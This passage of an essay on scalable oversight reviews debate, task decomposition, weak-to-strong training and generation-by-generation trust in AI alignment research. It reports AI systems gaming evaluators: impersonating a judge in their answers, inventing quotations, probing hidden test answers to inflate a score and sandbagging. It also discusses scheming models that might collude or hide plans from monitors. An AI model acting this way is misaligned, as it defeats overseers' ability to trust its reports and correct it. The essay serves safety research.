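- Could the model tell that it was being tested?
- Do the questions resemble the ones on which its honesty will matter?

A simple program can compare the logs with the report. An assistant can find out what the model knew by asking it the same questions when it has no reason to lie. The reviewer can read a sample of the scoring rules to see whether lying raised the model's score. If a question is still too large, the assistants can divide it again. The reviewer then combines the answers and accepts the agent's conclusion only if every part of the argument holds.

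Some parts remain hard to judge, such as whether the model recognised the test and whether the questions were the right ones. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true of alignment research. They also point out that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions.

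Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could split the task into many parts and listen to AI debates. Expert string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work. He expects scalable oversight to be substantially easier for research at the level of top human experts, which is all an alignment MVP has to produce.

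Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses opposing AI systems to find the weak point in a claim. One copy of a capable model defends the agent's conclusion, another attacks it, and the reviewer judges. The two copies' rewards sum to 1, so each gains only at the other's expense.

The critic can focus on one flaw rather than discuss all 2,000 questions. It might argue that every question with a reward for lying contained an unusual phrase, so the model could have recognised the test. The defender replies that the agent removed the phrase in a second run and got the same result. The critic answers that lying earned nothing in the second run. The reviewer can check that claim without reading the rest of the logs. If it is true, the second run doesn't answer the objection, and the reviewer has found a serious gap.

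Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. This may not hold if the critic can't find the flaw, or can't get the judge to understand it. There may also be no single fact the judge can check to settle the dispute. For example, both debaters might agree about everything in the logs but give plausible arguments for opposite views on whether a model that is honest on these questions would also be honest about its successor.

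### How well debate has worked

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler form of AI help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or the people alone.

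The early debate experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between two strong models about a text that a weaker judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks that combine text with images. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task when the researchers assigned that answer at random. But when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

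So part of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters passing on evidence. That could still help a safety reviewer, who is allowed to see the logs but can't read them all. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can already see the problem and the proposed answer. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. A critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. For three pairs, debate raised the judge's score, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy,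 mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

Debate made no difference on the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on debate. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

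The largest recent study with human judges had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic, so some groups initially scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

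| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvements in the table are statistically significant, but the declines are not. Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, though an individual judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a weak basis for a safety decision. Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more reliable, with 74% of judgements correct when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could act on those judgements and investigate the rest, which would probably be the majority.

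Judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

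Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would also favour tricks that work. Since only one side used a trick in each debate, the experiment doesn't show whether the effects cancel out when both sides use tricks.

### What happens when AI systems train on debate

Training a debater to win can reward it for exploiting weaknesses in the judge as well as in its opponent's argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker AI judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model solved mathematics problems, and the judge decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

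Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. For example, it wrote comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and kept it. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

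(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers can't tell when to stop training if they don't know the right answers.

The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

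With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped the judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more after training has taught a critic to bluff than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which used debaters not trained to win.

All of this was in mathematics, where each question has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that in fuzzier subjects, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning. Alignment researchers most need the help in those subjects.

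### Whether the regress returns

Debate offers a way to avoid the regress that seems to restart when one AI checks another, because the developer doesn't have to trust either debater. Even a critic that cares only about winning can expose a real flaw.

Some evidence suggests that rewards can override a debater's instructions. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. During training it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more easily. But the critic also learned to ignore an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because it got more reward for attacking them. Kenton and colleagues describe these instructions as a fairly mild test. A model that had acquired an unwanted goal in training might be much harder to redirect.

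Opposed incentives also help only if the critic can find the flaw. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot and both miss it. The debaters must also care more about winning than about any aim they share. Two copies of a scheming model might both want a misaligned successor to pass its safety assessment, so the critic might lose on purpose.

The developer also needs a reliable judge. People can't judge all the debates that training requires, so an AI will have to judge most of them. This brings back part of the regress in a milder form. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was easy to fool, not disloyal, and developers can measure how often a judge is fooled by testing it on questions with known answers.

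Adding more AI judges can improve accuracy only slightly. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

Discussion among similar judges can favour the wrong answer. In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in a correct minority changed their minds 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority did so 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, correct minorities changed their minds 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%, so discussion was more likely to correct a mistake. Using different models makes a shared error less likely, though it doesn't remove the need to trust a judge.

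The regress stops when a debate reduces the dispute to something that people can check, or that an AI judge can check with a reliability people have measured. In the honesty test example, a reviewer can check whether the second run gave the model an incentive to lie. The reviewer can't similarly check whether the result predicts what the model will do when it assesses its successor, so they still have to rely on their own judgement or trust an AI's.

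### Using checkable research to improve the checking

Carlsmith's proposal to use automated empirical research to improve the judging of conceptual work applies to debate and decomposition. If agents can do empirical research as well as top human experts, they can run a huge number of experiments on both and propose methods that people haven't thought of.

His basic test is to find a question whose answer the researchers know, and see whether a method leads people who don't know it to the right answer. For instance, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't specialise in string theory would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.

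Carlsmith suggests several tests for philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where known answers are harder to find. Researchers could put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument and test whether people who miss it can find it with AI help. They could train a model only on data from before a certain date and score its predictions of later events. They could also build a simulated society, ask for forecasts of its future, and run the simulation to check them.

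Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses agents to look for them.

These tests avoid the simple circle in which an AI vouches for itself. People can check the method's results against known answers, so they could adopt a new form of debate without trusting the agent that designed it. They would also learn how often the method fails. If reviewers using it found nine out of ten hidden errors, a developer would have some idea of how much to trust their approval.

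But that figure would apply only to real errors that are about as hard to find as the ones hidden for the test. People can hide only mistakes they can think of, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes people wouldn't recognise. Agents could hide less familiar mistakes, which would make the test more realistic, but a scheming agent could leave out the kind of error it planned to use later.

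Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help, because companies will want AI systems for other work that is hard to evaluate, such as designing products or planning a business strategy. Methods for judging that work might carry over to alignment research. He sees limits to this, since a failed business plan usually does less damage than a flawed safety case, and the methods may be developed too late. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers have made minimal progress on training agents to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably, despite considerable effort.

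Carlsmith accepts that even the best forms of scalable oversight might not extend human judgement very far. In that case, he would put more weight on evidence about the AI itself. Agents could take models trained on problems that people can evaluate, test them on harder problems that people can still evaluate, and use the results to predict how they will perform when nobody can evaluate the answers.

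## Weaker supervisors training stronger models

People who can't reliably evaluate an AI's work can still use their unreliable judgements to train it. A stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels sometimes performs better than that supervisor, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

The effect bears on premise 3, that developers can know an AI is aligned only if they already have the research they wanted from it. This premise is more plausible if a model can never become more reliable than the judgement used to train it. Any flaw in people's idea of good alignment research would then pass to generation 0 and on to its successors, so people would need a nearly perfect idea of it before they began. But if a student can be more reliable than its supervisor, people can start with an imperfect idea. Reviewers who recognise sound research 70% of the time might train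 a model that recognises it 85% of the time. The developer would still have to confirm that the training had worked, which is the other half of the premise.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a supervisor labels thousands of statements as true or false, and 60% of its labels are right. Suppose also that its errors fall at random. A student that is right about a share *s* of the statements will agree with the labels on

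0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*

of them. This increases with *s*, so training the student to agree with the labels favours a student that is right about everything, even though such a student disagrees with 40% of the labels.

Now suppose the supervisor's errors follow a rule, such as "mark every long statement as true". A student that learns this rule can agree with all the labels, while a truthful student still agrees with only 60% of them, so training favours the student that learns the rule. What the student learns depends on whether the truth or the supervisor's mistakes are easier for it to learn.

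A student can learn the truth more easily if it already has some grasp of the subject from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Drawing out this knowledge is easier for the supervisor than teaching it. Theoretical work supports this explanation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that without pre-training, noise in the labels prevents a strong model from learning from a weak supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that, in simple mathematical models, a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own pre-training for harder ones that the teacher can't capture.

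### The 2023 experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They followed three steps for each task.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. This was the student.
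3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This was the strong ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor, 0 means it did no better, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In the example, the student still gets 19% of the questions wrong, and its PGR doesn't show which ones.

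The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot responses people prefer.

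| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training through two models of intermediate size |
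| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels, which recovered roughly another 10–20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the effect was weakest in reward modelling. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to alignment, because developers use reward models to train assistants to behave as people want. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. The experiments used 2023 models, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current models.

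The confidence method allows the student to disagree with its supervisor. It trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor labels a statement true (1) and the student thinks it is false (0), the target is 0.25, which is closer to the student's answer. This helps if the student is right, but it also makes the student more confident in its mistakes. Burns and colleagues also assumed that half the examples in each batch were true, which roughly matched their benchmarks. Someone looking for rare acts of sabotage among thousands of honest results would have to assume a different fraction, and might not know which one to use.

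### AI agents work on the problem

Weak-to-strong training is convenient for anyone who wants to automate alignment research because a program can calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). In 2026 Anthropic let AI agents look for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in separate workspaces. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments, and shared results and code.

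The supervisor was a small open model. The student, which had about eight times as many parameters, had to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send the student's predictions to a remote program that returned a PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, and their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

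The human researchers only adjusted known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test data more like data for choosing between methods, so the 0.97 is probably partly due to the agents selecting lucky results. People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

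One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows that a supervisor may need to contribute very little, because almost all the knowledge comes from the strong student model. The method searches the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a direction that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones. The weak supervisor's labels then help determine which end of the direction means "right" and which training examples deserve more weight. Finally, the method rewards the student for giving the same judgment when the two responses swap places.

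Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were worse for code.

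A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. One of the leading methods produced an improvement of half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Anthropic describes the method they applied as the agents' most effective, but in Wen and colleagues' account it scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. So nobody has shown whether the best method works at that scale.

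### Scores without learning

The agents also found several ways to get a high PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also identified which solutions came from the same AI model, since some models were right more often than others.

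Some agents uncovered hidden test answers by submitting their predictions, changing a single answer and submitting them again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. They did this for the five test examples they were least sure of. Others trained the student from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next student.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries, but when they patched the test, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

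A developer who looked only at the PGR would have thought that weak supervision was working, when the agents had bypassed the supervisor. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding even worked on test questions that Wen and colleagues had made different from the training questions, so they recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. In the August 2026 study described earlier, Chen and colleagues limit their results to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

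Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as scoping a research project, which would extend the approach to research that nobody can score. But the methods would first have to work on tasks unlike those the agents developed them on, and so far they have only sometimes done so.

### When the student does no better

Other recent experiments suggest that transfer can fail when supervisors have to label unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues took a weak model trained to classify ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on its labels performed worse than the weak model. Human reviewers could be in a similar position if they learned to judge research on one kind of AI system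 and then had to judge work on a very different one.

Jeon and colleagues propose using several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, even without information about their accuracy. The method did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data. It should help when supervisors make different mistakes, but if they all make the same mistake, it would count as agreement and the student would learn it in the first stage.

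A concept may also be hard to draw out because another one is more prominent in the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use either no labels or labels only for much easier questions. They didn't test weak-to-strong training, but the methods they did test are meant to recover the same kind of knowledge, and some resemble the confidence method. In one experiment, models judged whether public statements were factually correct. With almost every method, the models' answers matched the political leaning of the statements better than their accuracy.

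In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues added a remark that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. The methods' confidence was also about as high on questions of political value, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

These methods can't elicit a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model asked only to pick the better poem had no way to guess this preference, and elicitation without labels failed. Sound alignment research is a much less arbitrary concept, and a capable model may well have it. But the model may have an even clearer concept of research that reviewers like, and the two concepts would usually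 lead to the same judgments on the examples people can judge.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The main objection to relying on weak supervision is that a very capable student might learn to predict its supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. With plain training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence method, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

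Future models may be able to do something similar without being shown the answer. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Suppose reviewers tend to accept a safety assessment if it is long and uses familiar methods. A student that learned this tendency would agree with the reviewers' labels more often than one that judged the assessments correctly. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of systematic error.

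Defenders of the approach can point out that in the 2023 experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. This is encouraging because a more capable model might be expected to imitate better. But before the experiments, those students had not been trained to imitate small language models, whereas every language model is trained to imitate people. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have inflated their results.

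Developers could also stop training before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the final PGR (performance gap recovered), but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

Theoretical papers give similar advice but don't remove the difficulty. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) finds that the student's performance drifts towards the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends avoiding excessive training, and adds that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows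 that, in its mathematical framework, combining a biased base model with biased labels doesn't generally lead to the right answer, even with more data of the same kind.

Whether this defeats the approach depends on whether reviewers tend to make the same mistakes or different ones. Alignment researchers can investigate that only on questions that somebody has already answered.

### Without an answer key

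The same limitation applies to the PGR. Researchers can calculate it because they know the right answers, which they use to measure both the student's performance and the ceiling. If a developer trains a model to judge whether a new safety assessment is sound, nobody can calculate how much of the gap it has recovered.

Known answers can also make the tests too easy. The student may have seen similar questions and answers in its pre-training data, while knowledge beyond any human's would not appear there. Burns and colleagues have a partial reply, from an experiment in which the student had learned about images without ever seeing labels for them. The weak supervisor classified 56.6% of images correctly, the strong ceiling was 74.9% and the student reached 64.2%, so the PGR was

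(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) ≈ 0.42.

So weak supervision can draw out knowledge that no person expressed in the student's training data. But people can recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for knowledge that no person has.

For questions without known answers, Burns and colleagues suggest looking for other signs that the student has learned the right concept, such as consistent answers and occasional disagreement with its supervisor. These checks can expose some failures, but they are less useful against a student that has learned a different concept that is equally coherent. A model that always predicted what a particular reviewer would say could be quite consistent, and so could the models that sorted statements by politics instead of by accuracy.

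*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which a strong model is confidently wrong about examples in its supervisor's blind spots. A good average score can hide these errors. The results suggest that the variance of the strong model's confidence scores could give an early warning of them. If that holds on other tasks, developers could use it to decide which answers to investigate, though they would still need another way to find out whether those answers were wrong.

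Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct answers for the real task, a method's failures can go unnoticed until one is catastrophic. They recommend testing methods on datasets that contain the problems developers expect in real use.

### A student with its own aims

The student errors discussed so far come from learning the wrong thing. A scheming student might be able to answer correctly but do so only where the supervisor could detect a wrong answer. The supervisor's labels would then reveal no errors, and further training on them would not correct the student's behavior.

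*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that strong students behaved well in areas their supervisors understood but badly in areas the supervisors didn't. This happened even when the students were trained only on examples that the supervisor had labelled correctly and confidently. Adding a model of intermediate ability helped somewhat. The paper calls the behaviour deception, but a student with no hidden aim could behave the same way because it received worse training in the areas its supervisor didn't understand.

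Burns and colleagues didn't try to solve scheming. Their plan assumes that a base model, which has only been pre-trained, will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and so won't scheme. They say that researchers need to test this assumption. It is more plausible for a base model than for an agent trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and an automated alignment researcher would probably be such an agent.

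The more recent *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested weak supervision on models that had been trained to deliberately underperform on mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers first trained these models to imitate a weaker model's solutions, which stopped the sandbagging. They then used reinforcement learning, with the weaker model still supervising, to bring out the rest of the models' ability.

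Both stages mattered, because models trained with reinforcement learning alone almost always learned to reward hack, and those trained with imitation alone didn't reach their full performance if the supervisor was much weaker. The result is a good reply to the claim that a weak supervisor can never get honest effort from a stronger model that doesn't want to give it.

The reply depends on the model being unable to tell whether it is in training or in use. If it can tell, it may perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the researchers had produced the sandbagging artificially, so it may have been easier to remove than a habit a model developed by itself. The tasks were also short, and a long research project would give a saboteur many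 more opportunities to do damage, for example by reading data from the wrong file.

Even a complete success would provide evidence about the model's abilities but little about its motives. A student that wants to help and a scheming student that expects its answers to be checked could both reach a PGR of 1. The experiments support the narrower claim that an imperfect supervisor can often recover knowledge a stronger model already has, if the concept is prominent in the model and the supervisor's errors are hard to copy.

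That could still help against the regress. Burns and colleagues suggest drawing out specific judgements from a base model, such as whether code contains a hidden way for an attacker to get in. People could test the model on flaws they had planted themselves, then use it to inspect a research agent's work, which would give them evidence from outside the agent. As with any second AI, though, they would need a reason beyond its test scores to trust it on flaws unlike the ones they had planted.

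## Extending trust from one model generation to the next

A developer could use the previous model, which has already passed its own assessment, to inspect a new one. If each generation helps to assess the next, people only have to assess the first one without AI help. This is an argument by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something is true of every whole number.

Let T(N) stand for "the developer has good grounds to rely on generation N for research on generation N+1". The argument has two premises:

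- **Base case:** T(0). People can vet the first model themselves.
- **Inductive step:** if T(N), then T(N+1). A trustworthy generation N, working with people, can align and assess a slightly more capable generation N+1.

T(1) follows from T(0), T(2) follows from T(1), and so on for as many generations as the developer builds. No model has to certify itself, so the argument avoids simple circularity. If both premises of the induction are true, premise 3 of the regress objection is false, because the research people need to assess generation 0 is different from the research they want generation 0 to do.

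In a proof by induction, a mathematician proves the inductive step once, for every N. Developers have to establish each step when they reach it, because they don't know what later generations will be like. Success at the first three steps is some evidence about the fourth, but the fourth model may have an ability that the earlier ones lacked.

T(N) must also include everything the next step needs. Suppose generation 1 is honest and harmless but a poor judge of experiments. Most people would call it aligned, but the developer couldn't rely on its assessment of generation 2, so the chain would end there. The base case is demanding for the same reason. Current models may well not be schemers, but they skip the hard parts of long tasks without mentioning it, so people would have to do much of the judging at the first step.

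### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this kind of induction into a training method. A human expert H trains an AI called X, and several copies of X help H to do it. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the expert and the copies working together. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question and chooses a useful subquestion. A copy of X answers it, H chooses another, and after a fixed number of these H gives a final answer.
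2. A second model learns to predict H's choices, so that H doesn't have to make them millions of times.
3. The second model takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give the same final answers on its own.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. The supervisor stays a little ahead of X because it consists of H working with several copies of X.

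One of the test tasks involves a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items. The question is where an item *x* ends up after somebody repeats the shuffle *k* times, written σᵏ(*x*). H can look up the result of a single shuffle. For 16 shuffles, H uses the rule

σ¹⁶(*x*) = σ⁸(σ⁸(*x*)).

H asks X where the item goes after eight shuffles, then where an item in that position goes after eight more. H can answer questions about two or three shuffles without X's help, and these are the base case. X progressed from these to questions about 63 shuffles.

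X learned this task and four others almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. H answered 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. So a supervisor who knows only how to split a problem can train a system to solve it, at least on tasks like these.

But H was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. They assume that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy, even if only slightly and even if the copies work one after another. In their example of comparing two designs for a transit system, copies of X would estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks. H would combine the findings, which takes value judgements that X is supposed to learn along with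 the skill.

The method doesn't guarantee anything about what else X learns. X imitates the final answers and may reach them in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since splitting a problem into independent parts is often inefficient. But it also means that checking every subquestion isn't enough to check X, because an X with a hidden objective could give the same answers throughout training.

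*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a human with access to the model also inspects the model whenever its imitation target changes. This adds a check to each step of the induction, but it also makes the step harder to establish, because the inspector must be able to find a hidden objective as well as answer questions.

### Clymer's route to a hand-off

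Joshua Clymer thinks that human safety researchers should mainly aim to replace themselves safely, and leave aligning superintelligence to the systems that replace them. He argues that this is easier because people can evaluate weaker systems better than superintelligent ones. The replacement could do all the remaining work itself, or build a more capable successor and hand the work over again. A developer could also start by asking the replacement for advice on whether to trust it with either job.

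Clymer asks only whether a hand-off would be safer than continued human oversight. He says it would be if the AI were both more trustworthy than the people it replaces and more capable at everything the work requires. He expects capability to be fairly easy to test. Developers could question the model, watch it work inside the company, and leave a year or two of research out of its training data to see whether it makes the same discoveries. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because the model must be about as safe during the real work as it appeared to be in tests.

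To show how trust might carry over, he imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it create and check a simulation that can work for six months, which then creates one that can work for a year, and so on. Twelve doublings would turn three months into about a thousand years, and at each step the new system would face work only somewhat longer than its tests.

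Clymer then asks what could make a well-behaved model suddenly behave very badly. He thinks good behaviour usually carries over between similar tasks, so a drastic change suggests intent. An outsider might have tampered with the training data, for instance. If developers can rule out outsiders, the remaining possibility is that the model itself intends the change. It might do every six-month task properly while planning to sabotage the work as soon as developers ask it to build its successor.

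No test on ordinary tasks would distinguish this model from a trustworthy one. But the model has to reason about when to change its behavior, and Clymer hopes that developers could detect that reasoning or train models that never develop it. If so, this narrower problem could replace the very hard one of predicting how a model will behave on work far beyond any test. He considers the narrower problem the main one that human researchers need to solve.

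Small faults might still build up from step to step. Clymer compares a system's alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new task nudges the ball, and it rolls back if the models notice and repair the damage, but a hard enough push would send it over the edge. He says he doesn't know whether alignment works like this. He adds that the models mustn't all fail in the same circumstances, because if they were identical copies, one persuasive argument could change the aims of every copy and leave none to object.

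As a second layer of defence, Clymer proposes that the models keep testing one another, with the tests arranged so that several models would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice. Each round would also be used to estimate how reliable the next will be, and the work would stop if the next round seemed likely to be unreliable. This is another induction, but it doesn't assume the models are aligned. Clymer expects it to fail eventually as the models become more capable.

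### Objections to Clymer's argument

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. If the judges of an essay contest always reward the same comforting mistake, an AI trained on their verdicts will learn the mistake. Clymer answered that developers should train the AI to imitate how reasonable people revise their opinions given new evidence, rather than train it on people's current opinions. They should then let it do far more of this revision than people have time for. That is a better target, but somebody still has to recognise good reasoning in a subject where their own conclusions may be badly wrong.

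A second critic asked what developers would do once they had caught a model planning to defect, since training it to stop might only make it better at hiding. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the behaviour was gone. The critic replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the problem or just the warning sign. Clymer agreed that the work would be tricky and require some paranoia. A second tool helps if it works on a different principle from the first, but if both read the model's written reasoning, a model can evade both by not writing down its plans.

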